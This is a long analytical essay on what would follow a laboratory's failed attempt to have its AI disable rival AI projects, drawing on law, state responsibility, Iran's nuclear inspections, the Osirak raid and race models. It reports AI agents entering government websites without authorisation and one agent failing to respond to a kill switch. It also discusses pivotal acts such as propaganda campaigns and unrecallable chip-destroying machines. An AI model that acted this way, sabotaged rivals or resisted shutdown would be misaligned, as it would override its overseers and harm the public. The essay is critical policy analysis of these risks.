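A criminal investigation would probably come first. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer without authorisation. Boston 25 News reported that some lawyers doubted the law applied to the 2026 incidents, because no company seemed to have told its agents to break into anything. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". A laboratory that ordered its AI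 to disable its rivals would have shown that intent, quite possibly in writing. Its leaders might argue that they had to act to save humanity, but American courts generally accept a defence of necessity only when the danger was imminent and no lawful step could have averted it. The danger from a rival's unfinished model would be unlikely to meet that test.

Police could then seize the laboratory's computers and models, but they couldn't be sure they had every copy. A trained model is a set of files, and another copy could be on a rented server abroad. Police would also have to decide whether to switch the system off. Doing so might end an attack still in progress, or it might disable the only system able to undo the damage. The system might also fail to switch off. Tom's Hardware reported that one OpenAI agent failed to respond when a "kill switch" was activated. If the AI could keep the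 police out, the laboratory would be in open revolt against its government, and the government would probably send soldiers.

Suppliers can act faster than any court. Cloud companies normally forbid customers to use their machines for attacks and can suspend an account the same day. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also build AI, so a laboratory that attacked every rival project would be attacking the companies that rent it computers. Losing its chip supply would take longer to hurt the laboratory, which would keep the chips it already owned. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their experiments are unsafe. He was disagreeing with Amodei's proposal, not threatening to withhold chips, but Nvidia's position in the chip market would make such a threat serious. A supplier with money invested in the laboratory might hesitate, though probably not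 after losing its own data centres.

Rivals, their customers and state governments would sue the laboratory. California's suit against OpenAI asks a court to order changes in the company's practices, make it give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state cites 80 known incidents, which OpenAI reported. If a court counted each as one violation by both OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day on its internal review. A court might count violations differently, but orders restricting the company's work would still matter much more. In September Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval, according to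 WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), and such an order could close a laboratory in practice.

The laboratory's economic importance might not protect it from such suits. California sued OpenAI even though investment in AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped move the state budget from deficit to surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

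Staff would meanwhile start leaving, some because the attack appalled them and others because their lawyers told them to cooperate before a colleague did. In the OpenAI board crisis of 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave within days. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and Florida's lawyers quoted him in their motion within three weeks. Coxon was protesting about the race, and people leaving after a failed attempt would have much more to tell prosecutors. Many would also take their skills to the laboratory's competitors.

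Nationalisation, in which the government takes control of the laboratory, would probably be the last response in a country with independent courts and an earlier one in China. A government might nationalise the laboratory rather than close it because it wants the AI. In September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Officials who think this way are unlikely to delete the most capable system in the country. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the director of national intelligence, and a senior Pentagon official is designing the force's system for reporting incidents. These roles fall far short of nationalisation, but they suggest that national security officials would be involved from the start. A laboratory that tried to keep dangerous AI from everyone else could therefore lose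 its own AI to a government that intends to race.

### When other governments blame the home state

Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for a company's conduct if it directed or controlled that conduct or later adopted it as its own, but not merely because the company is based there. In 1980 the International Court of Justice found that Iran's leaders had turned the occupation of the American embassy in Tehran into an act of the state by endorsing it. A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible when mines in its waters damaged British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning.

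The American government might truthfully say that it neither ordered a laboratory's attack nor knew about it. But if laboratories have to report incidents immediately, officials will find it harder to claim that they did not know what the laboratories' systems were doing. Nationalising the laboratory would look even worse from abroad. Chinese leaders would see an American company disable Chinese data centres and, perhaps a week later, the American government take possession of the system that did it. They could easily conclude that the government had adopted the attack as its own, even if it meant only to bring a criminal company under control.

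Clayton holds companies responsible for AI that hacks websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Australia likewise directed its complaints at OpenAI after the company's agents entered several government websites, including a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the breaches and the delay in reporting them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The committee then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and requiring companies that train models in Australia to give security agencies early access to new ones, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent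 safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

This was an unusually mild international incident. Australia is an American ally that wants investment from AI companies, and OpenAI said that its agents had accessed no personal health records. Communication was still poor. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister's office did not hear for another nine days. If China's data centres had just failed, its government would probably have to decide how to respond much sooner, and without a confession from the company responsible.

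Beijing would also have no direct way to punish the laboratory. Chinese police can't arrest people in San Francisco, and a missile strike on the company's offices would be an attack on the United States. Beijing could demand that Washington hand over the culprits, seize American companies' property in China, or retaliate against other American AI projects. Each of these would turn the matter into a dispute between two governments, which could escalate even if both accepted that a private company had started it.

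### Whether every government would become an enemy

Critch argued in 2022 that merely intending to shut down other laboratories does harm. In the online discussion that followed, one participant asked what the laboratory was supposed to do after destroying everyone else's AI chips. The participant argued that every government would treat the laboratory as an enemy and would destroy it unless it could defend itself. Countries would rebuild the chip factories, and the race would resume in a more hostile world. To avoid this, the laboratory would need an AI that could defeat every army. The laboratory would probably then have to govern the world, or control the people who did, to keep society from collapsing. The participant doubted that such an AI would be much easier to build safely than one fully aligned with human values. If so, the plan loses much of its appeal, which was that it needed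 only a limited AI.

A defender of pivotal acts answered that destroying the chips would not count as one unless something also stopped anyone from making new ones. This is correct as a definition, but a laboratory that destroyed the chips and could not stop others from replacing them would still face the consequences the critic described.

The defender also argued that the laboratory might not need military power. Its AI could win governments over with propaganda, or release tiny machines that destroy AI chips, do little else and are extremely hard to eradicate. The defender offered these as illustrations, not realistic plans. The critic replied that propaganda on that scale would amount to ruling the world, and that people would find ways to build chips the machines did not recognise. Either method would also make failure worse. Governments that discovered the propaganda would have a common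 enemy, and machines nobody could recall would be a continuing attack on every country, including the laboratory's own.

Another participant suggested a cyberattack that disables one dangerous rival AI and has no other effect. This would provoke the least anger and might go unnoticed. However, it would stop only one project, so the laboratory would have to repeat the attack whenever a new one appeared, and would risk getting caught each time.

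Other defenders compared acting alone with getting the major governments to act together. One thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude easier, even after allowing for other people's reactions. He gave no calculation, and he compared only the chances of success, leaving out what happens to everyone else when the attempt fails.

The objection is especially persuasive about failed attempts, since a laboratory whose AI could hold off every government would probably not have failed. But it exaggerates how quickly governments would destroy the laboratory. Foreign powers could not bomb the laboratory without attacking its home state, and the home state would have good reason to take it over intact.

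How soon the race resumed would depend on what the laboratory had destroyed. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a year's production equals the entire existing stock, so surviving factories could replace every lost chip in about a year. Destroying the factories would cause a longer delay, because an advanced chip plant takes years to build and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Several years might be enough for alignment research to catch up, but the people who had planned to do that research would by then be in custody, in court or working for the government.

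## Secrecy and the loss of inspection

How long a failed attack delays a rival depends partly on how much the rival can rebuild in secret. The attack makes hiding easier because the rival learns which sites the attacker had found and which it had probably missed or could not reach. The rival also learns from the wreckage which walls and tunnels held. If it intends to continue, it can use this information to choose new sites that the attacker has shown no sign of knowing about, split the work among more of them, and put the most valuable equipment deeper underground.

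An attack also gives the government a reason to keep inspectors out. In peacetime, an inspector's inventory can reassure other countries that a programme is as peaceful as its owner claims. After an attack, the attacker could use the same inventory to learn what survived and where to aim next. If the government refuses inspection, everyone else knows less about a programme that the government may now want more than ever. Iran is an unusually well-documented case because inspectors were in the country when the bombing began.

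### Iran before and after June 2025

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that raise the share of the isotope needed for a chain reaction. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether governments divert nuclear material to weapons, inspected Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026).

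The agency's knowledge already had serious gaps before the strikes, which made them much worse. In February 2021 Iran stopped allowing the wider inspections it had accepted under the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to the agency. Parliament had passed the law requiring these restrictions a few days after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist, although the law's stated aim was to get sanctions lifted. By May 2025 the agency no longer had "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of what Iran possessed and where, according to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025).

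On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. The agency cancelled the visit because Israel began bombing Iran that day. On 22 June the United States also struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the centres of Iran's nuclear programme. Israel's campaign lasted until 24 June.

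By the end of June the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. It lets the country's Supreme National Security Council withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

Iran has refused inspections selectively since then, according to the IAEA's own records. The agency's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, lists at least one inspection at every undamaged facility except an unfinished power station, but none at the eight facilities damaged in the strikes or at the new Isfahan plant. The Jerusalem Post described a broader refusal, writing that Iran had not given the agency access to any of its nuclear facilities.

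In Cairo in September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for inspecting all the sites. Iran took no steps to carry out the deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Iran's security council had warned that renewed hostile measures would end the deal. On 20 November the agency's board requested regular reports on Iran's enriched uranium, including its quantities and locations, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. The United States sits on the board, so officials in Tehran could easily have seen the request for locations as a way to get a list of targets.

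The second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, ended even the selective access. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. As of 13 November they had not returned to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

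The most serious uncertainty is about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the agency's estimate of Iran's stock when the bombing started. If Iran enriched it further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. By its own standard, the agency should be able to detect within a month that a country has diverted such material, but by November 2026 it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months. The Arms Control Association thinks the uranium probably survived the June strikes. In March 2026 the agency estimated that a little over 200 kg was still at Isfahan and that there was more at Natanz, but it could not confirm either, according to Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026). In February, satellite images had shown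 regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had kept some of the uranium, and the agency asked to inspect them. Iran replied that the tunnels had come under illegal attack.

### Why Iran keeps the inspectors out

Iran told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal inspection "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It added that removing the threats would allow more cooperation. The agency replied that Iran's obligations could not depend on whether the threats were removed.

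Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, suggested on 15 November that the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged sites to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Tehran has also argued that inspections during the war would gather intelligence for further attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the country had put sites underground to protect them from attack, not to conceal them, JNS's *Iran* reported.

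The fear is reasonable. Satellites can show a crater above Fordow, but an inspector could see whether the bombs had reached the centrifuge halls, which would help an attacker plan a second raid. The United States has frequently and publicly threatened another raid. But a government that had moved its uranium to a secret site would give the same explanation. Some of Iran's conditions also look more like bargaining than self-protection. Eslami demanded that the agency first condemn the strikes, but a condemnation would not make an inspector's findings less useful to an attacker.

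In its November report the agency suggested "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News. By the end of the month Iran had not accepted.

### What was hit again in 2026

Press reports disagree about which nuclear sites were hit in the second war. La Nouvelle Tribune wrote that Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had all been struck again. The IAEA added to the confusion when it said on 2 March that Natanz had escaped and then withdrew the statement a day later, according to TRT World's *IAEA reverses stance, confirms damage at Iran's Natanz nuclear site* (2026). AFP's *UN watchdog says no damage to Iran sites housing nuclear material* (2026) reported that the agency said on 4 March that no facility containing nuclear material had been damaged, presumably because the strikes at Natanz had damaged only entrances.

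The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) gives the fullest official account. Its findings compare with the damage from the first war as follows.

| Site | Damage in June 2025 | New damage from 28 February to 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fordow | Enrichment plant | None listed |
| Natanz | Two enrichment plants | Entrance buildings of the underground plant, and other buildings unrelated to nuclear work |
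| Isfahan | Four plants that process uranium | None listed |
| Khondab | Unfinished research reactor and heavy water plant | Severe damage to the heavy water plant |
| Bushehr | None | A structure about 350 metres from the reactor |

The attackers hit nuclear sites again, but the agency recorded no further damage to the enrichment halls. The reports conflict partly because "nuclear site" is a loose term. The agency, for example, does not count the heavy water plant as a nuclear facility. Its list is also limited because it was based on satellite images and Iran's own reports, and because it appeared before the United States resumed its attacks.

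### What the strikes achieved

Supporters of the June 2025 strikes on Iran can point to extensive damage. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the three bombed sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iranian officials have said the damage stopped the country from enriching uranium.

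On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had identified no activity to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in 2025 or 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, had reached a similar conclusion about enrichment in written testimony to Congress, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). It would be a considerable success for the attackers if Iran had lost its main plants and made no move to replace them for 16 months.

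But Grossi was speaking about the damaged facilities, where a government worried about another raid would be least likely to rebuild. Construction has continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep tunnel complex two kilometres south of Natanz that had not been struck in either war as of September 2026. Iran announced an underground centrifuge plant there in 2020, after suspected Israeli saboteurs damaged a workshop on the surface, according to *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS added that Iran had reportedly never answered requests from Grossi's agency for information and access.

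Analysts disagree about how much the 2025 strikes changed at the mountain. CSIS compared images from June and September 2025 and found a new wall around the site and two extended tunnel entrances that workers were covering with gravel and sand. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) described activity over the same months as a continuation of Iran's prewar work, with no expansion or acceleration. The evidence for 2026 is clearer. Iran International (2026) reported that CSIS saw more road activity than at any earlier time and that crews were hardening the tunnel entrances, though the site may not yet be able to enrich uranium. Ynet (2026) cited reports that Israeli intelligence believes Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges there, but nobody outside has been able to verify this.

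The link between attack and hardening is easier to see at a second site, Taleghan 2. Iran once used it for nuclear weapons research, and an Israeli air strike destroyed its building in October 2024. *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) reported that construction of a new building was under way by May 2025 and that builders were enclosing it in a concrete shell by late December. The new building holds a large cylinder that could be a chamber for testing high explosives, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025). Such a chamber would be useful for designing a bomb, though the purpose is not certain.

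The absence of visible rebuilding is more reassuring when any rebuilding would probably be detected. If an analyst initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iran is rebuilding its enrichment programme somewhere, and inspectors with full access would detect such work nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 4 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). If the analyst relies instead on satellites that would detect hidden work only three times in ten, finding nothing lowers it to about 23 per cent (0.21 ÷ 0.91). These percentages are made up, but Grossi's statement is evidence of the weaker, satellite kind, and he told the Security Council that nothing could replace access to the sites.

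Doubt this large can help justify another attack. President Trump has cited the need to deny Iran nuclear weapons as a major reason for the 2026 war, although his intelligence director saw no effort to rebuild. On 21 July he threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026). His government has also given other reasons for the war, so inspections might not have prevented it. But without inspections, neither Iran nor the war's opponents could prove that there was nothing to bomb. Chatham House pointed out that negotiators, too, have no agreed facts to start from.

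In October 2025 Grossi argued that attacks might have short-term effects but that only diplomacy could settle the doubts about Iran's nuclear programme, according to Iran International's *UN nuclear chief says military action cannot destroy Iran nuclear program* (2025). As head of the inspectorate he has an obvious interest in that view, but the Iranian record fits it fairly well so far. The strikes removed most of Iran's known enrichment capacity, but afterwards the attackers could not say what had happened to the uranium.

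### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. It takes a year or more to build, needs a large power connection, and gives off heat that thermal satellites can detect. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so sales and export records give a rough idea of how many a country has, though smuggling makes the count less reliable. An intelligence service that tracked construction, chips and electricity would have a reasonable estimate of a rival's computing power.

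That picture may reveal little about how close the rival is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this argument against MAIM, which requires states to notice a rival's dangerous project in time to sabotage it. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter as much as hardware, and none of them is visible from orbit. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington and many American developers in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, having used much less infrastructure than leading American laboratories.

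Trained models are even easier to conceal. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A laboratory that feared an attack could keep copies in several countries, and thieves could keep one without the laboratory's knowledge. Destroying the data centre where the model was trained would leave those copies intact.

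Training could also be spread across several sites. If a run needs 100,000 chips and each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a single site would draw 140 megawatts, which is difficult to disguise. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7 megawatts per site, about as much as many ordinary commercial data centres. Training would be slower, because the sites would have to keep exchanging results over connections much slower than those inside one building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a language model on machines spread over three continents, but the model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time. A state could probably hide some training this way, though it would take longer and cost more. It is unclear whether a state could hide the training of a frontier model.

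AI Frontiers considers two mistakes that poor observation could cause. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, and an attack based on that mistake could start a war. They might also miss a new model design and find out too late that China had taken a decisive lead. A government that knows it could make either mistake may attack rather than wait for better information, which adds to the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

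Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge states would need to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They expect espionage to help now, and suggest that AI-assisted verification could help in the distant future, when development may need less centralisation. The AI Frontiers article objects that these verification tools do not exist and may arrive after the critical period. It also warns that espionage good enough to monitor a rival could also steal its methods, so each side would treat the other's monitoring as a threat.

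A failed attack would make it even harder for the rivals to observe each other. Leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which lets foreigners test them, but Beijing could order the companies to stop. American laboratories have had weak security, which presumably makes them easier for China to watch, but they would tighten it. Both sides would also have a motive to spread false reports understating their progress. If the attack came through the victim's computer network, the victim's engineers would look for the intruder's way in and close it, and the attacker could lose the access it had used to choose its targets.

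### Where the nuclear comparison fails

If inspectors ever regain access, they could in principle account for nearly all of the 440.9 kg of uranium, because it is a physical material they can weigh. A model's weights are harder to account for because they are information and can be copied. A laboratory could delete a model in front of inspectors and still have another copy, and no search could prove that it didn't. Most practical inspection of AI would therefore have to concentrate on the chips, which nobody can copy.

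Iran also relies on centrifuges to enrich its uranium, and they have few other uses, so destroying them set it back. AI chips have many ordinary uses, and businesses that have nothing to do with building AGI already have many thousands of them. A state that lost its largest data centres could requisition those chips. It would lose time and some efficiency, but it would not have to start from nothing. In this respect, destroying known sites would probably achieve less against AI than it did against Iran.

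Secrecy would hurt AI companies more, however. Iran's enrichment programme doesn't depend on paying customers, whereas an AI company has to show people what its systems can do in order to sell them. A company that went into hiding would lose much of its income, along with some of its staff, because it recruits researchers who like to publish. That gives it a strong reason to stay visible even after an attack. A government project has no such reason, so if an attack led a state to take AI development away from companies and give it to the armed forces, outsiders would lose much of what they now learn from product launches and published research.

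AI also has much less inspection to lose. Iran had a legal duty to account for its nuclear material to an agency with decades of experience. AI has no comparable international inspectorate, and the Australian inquiry's recommendation to place independent experts inside leading companies has not been carried out. A failed attack might prevent such a system from ever being created, because governments would remember that inspectors' findings could be used to support an attack.

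Even with full access, AI inspectors would not know how often they needed to look. The IAEA can set a one-month target for detecting diverted uranium because physicists understand how a country turns such material into a bomb and roughly how long that takes. Nobody knows how long it would take to turn a given model and a given number of chips into a superintelligence.

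## Faster and less careful development by rivals

A rival that survives a failed attack may develop AI faster than before, less carefully, or both. Faster work reduces the delay that the attacker hoped to gain, while less careful work makes the finished system more dangerous even if it arrives late. Either change can happen without the other. A government might spend much more on its AI programme and still test every system thoroughly, while a company that has lost half its chips might fall behind its old schedule and skip safety tests to catch up.

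### How much extra speed cancels a delay

Suppose that a rival has W years of work left at its present pace, and an attack stops that work for D years. If the rival then works s times as fast as before, it finishes D + W/s years after the attack. The rival meets its original schedule if s = W/(W − D). With three years of work left and one year lost, a 50 per cent speed-up would cancel the delay. A 20 per cent speed-up would cancel half of it, because the rival would finish after three and a half years instead of four.

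The speed-up needed to cancel a one-year stoppage depends heavily on when the attack comes:

| Work left at the time of the attack | Speed-up that cancels a one-year stoppage |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 11 per cent |
| 5 years | 25 per cent |
| 3 years | 50 per cent |
| 2 years | 100 per cent |
| 18 months | 200 per cent |

A rival can easily make up the time lost to an early attack by working faster afterwards. This is harder after a late attack because less work remains to speed up, and if the stoppage lasts as long as the remaining work would have taken, no speed-up can recover the lost time. An attacker therefore has a reason to wait, but nobody outside a project knows exactly how much work it has left, and an attacker that waits too long loses the chance.

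The speed-up a rival needs also depends on the kind of damage. If an attack destroys D years of finished work but lets the rival carry on at once, a rival that had W years of work left must work (W + D)/W times as fast to finish on its original date. With three years left and one year's work destroyed, that is a speed-up of only 33 per cent. Wrecking a data centre is closer to a stoppage, and corrupting a training run is closer to a loss of finished work.

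Research speed rises less than proportionally with spending. If it rose with the square root of spending, a 50 per cent speed-up would cost 2.25 times as much. That rule is only an assumption, but the real cost of a speed-up is probably steep, because new staff need training and some experiments can't be shortened. A rival already spending all it can raise would struggle to go much faster, but a government that had treated AI as one industry among many could easily find the money, and a failed attack might persuade it to do so.

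### Israel's strike on Osirak

The best-documented case of an attack that made its target try harder is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. According to the political scientist Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971. It asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium.

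Israel tried sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents bombed a French plant in La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, damaging the reactor cores before they were delivered to Iraq. They may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi programme. Iraq continued the programme, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor, which had not yet started operating. The raid lasted less than two minutes and killed a French technician, but no Israelis died.

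Many people consider the raid on Osirak a clear success, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Reiter doubts that the delay was substantial, because he doubts that the reactor would ever have produced a bomb. Estimates of its possible output ranged from the CIA's figure of about 1 kg of plutonium a year to Israel's of about 8 kg, and the Iraqis expected 2 kg. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, and Iraq may not have been able to build one that good.

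Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium in front of witnesses. French technicians were always at the reactor, and international inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used so much extra fuel that France, which supplied it, would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. Sceptics of inspection replied that Iraq could invent excuses to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed on site during those months, and the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. If Reiter is right, D was small from the start, because the bombers destroyed a reactor that Iraq could not have used to make a weapon without losing its fuel supply.

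Iraq expanded its nuclear programme after the raid, which further weakens the case for the attack. Saddam Hussein had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, in 1979. In September 1981 he brought Jafar back to work on the programme, which Jafar later ran, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures call for some caution because they come partly from the physicist Khidhir Hamza, whom a former colleague and a former weapons inspector accused of having had little to do with weapons research. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was a ruin, and built the new programme where they would not see it. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to put up walls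 that would blow away in a blast and leave the rest of the building standing.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and found that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite the programme's gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a nuclear weapon. She concluded that preventive attacks can increase the long-term risk that the target poses.

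Her account differs from Reiter's on whether Iraq was already trying to build a bomb before the raid. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one, and he thinks it an overstatement to say that the weapons programme began only after the raid. On his account, Israel sped up an existing effort. The result was worse for Israel in her account, because the raid led a country that had only been keeping its options open to decide to build a bomb.

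The slower route was uranium enrichment. With Osirak gone and France unwilling to rebuild it, Iraq gave up on getting plutonium from the reactor and tried several ways of enriching uranium before concentrating on centrifuges. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and planned to build a thousand, which Jafar expected to be ready in 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and would have been making enough for three more each year by 1997.

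Defenders of the raid argue that it still delayed Iraq long enough to keep it from getting a bomb. Jeremy Tamsett has made the most careful version of this case, arguing that Iraq never overcame the supply, scientific and engineering problems of enrichment. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argues more simply that the raid only set Iraq back, but for long enough that Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began, and that the sanctions and inspections after the war prevented him from ever getting one.

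Reiter answers that Tamsett assumed Osirak could produce 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. He also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several weapon-design problems that they would have faced with either material, so Iraq would probably not have had a bomb in time for the war even if Israel had not attacked the reactor. Pollack's argument is harder to dismiss because it needs only a short delay. But it relies on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in August 1990, which led to the war and then to inspections. No Israeli planner in 1981 could have counted on that. Without the invasion, Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, built by a much larger programme that no inspector had seen.

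### From one reactor to a race in AI

The single case of Osirak shows that an attack can turn a small, closely watched programme into a large secret one, but not how often this happens. Iran has reacted differently since 2025 and is not known to have repaired its bombed plants. Reiter and Tamsett disagree mostly about what would have happened in the 1980s without the Osirak raid, which cannot be tested. Many of the witnesses were Iraqi scientists who described their own work years later and had reputations to protect.

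The case also shows that trying harder doesn't always mean arriving sooner. Iraq multiplied its staff by more than 17 and its budget by 25, if the figures are right, but ten years later it still had no weapon. This is partly because the attack changed W as well as D. Iraq turned to enrichment, which was a slower route than plutonium would have been if nobody had been watching. A state that lost its best AI chips might also have to take a slower route, such as learning to train good models on fewer or older chips. However, those methods would still be useful once it replaced its hardware, and the state might end up further ahead than if it had never lost the chips.

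Iraq's nuclear programme could grow so much because it began with very little. Leading American laboratories have less room to accelerate, since they already compete fiercely for chips and researchers, but China may have more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence. If so, a failed American attempt to stop Chinese AI could lead China to start the programme that America feared, as the Osirak raid did in Iraq on Braut-Hegghammer's account.

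American export controls on AI chips are a milder test of whether a rival speeds up when it is denied technology. The United States uses them to stay ahead, not to end AI risk, and does not limit its own laboratories in return. Washington imposed the main controls in October 2022. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and in May 2024 Beijing created a new state fund of 344 billion yuan, roughly $47 billion, for its chip industry. China set up its first such fund in 2014, so the controls can at most have added urgency to an existing policy. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese companies have therefore had a reason to replace American chips and also a chance to go on buying them, which makes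 it very hard to say whether the controls have delayed China more than they will eventually speed it up. The controls have at least shown Beijing the risk of depending on foreign chips, and other countries will not be able to withhold the chips that China learns to make itself.

### Why more hostility means less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects care. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

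A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth almost s − Δ to the follower. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is better when

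s − Δ > s(1 − e), or in other words s > Δ/e.

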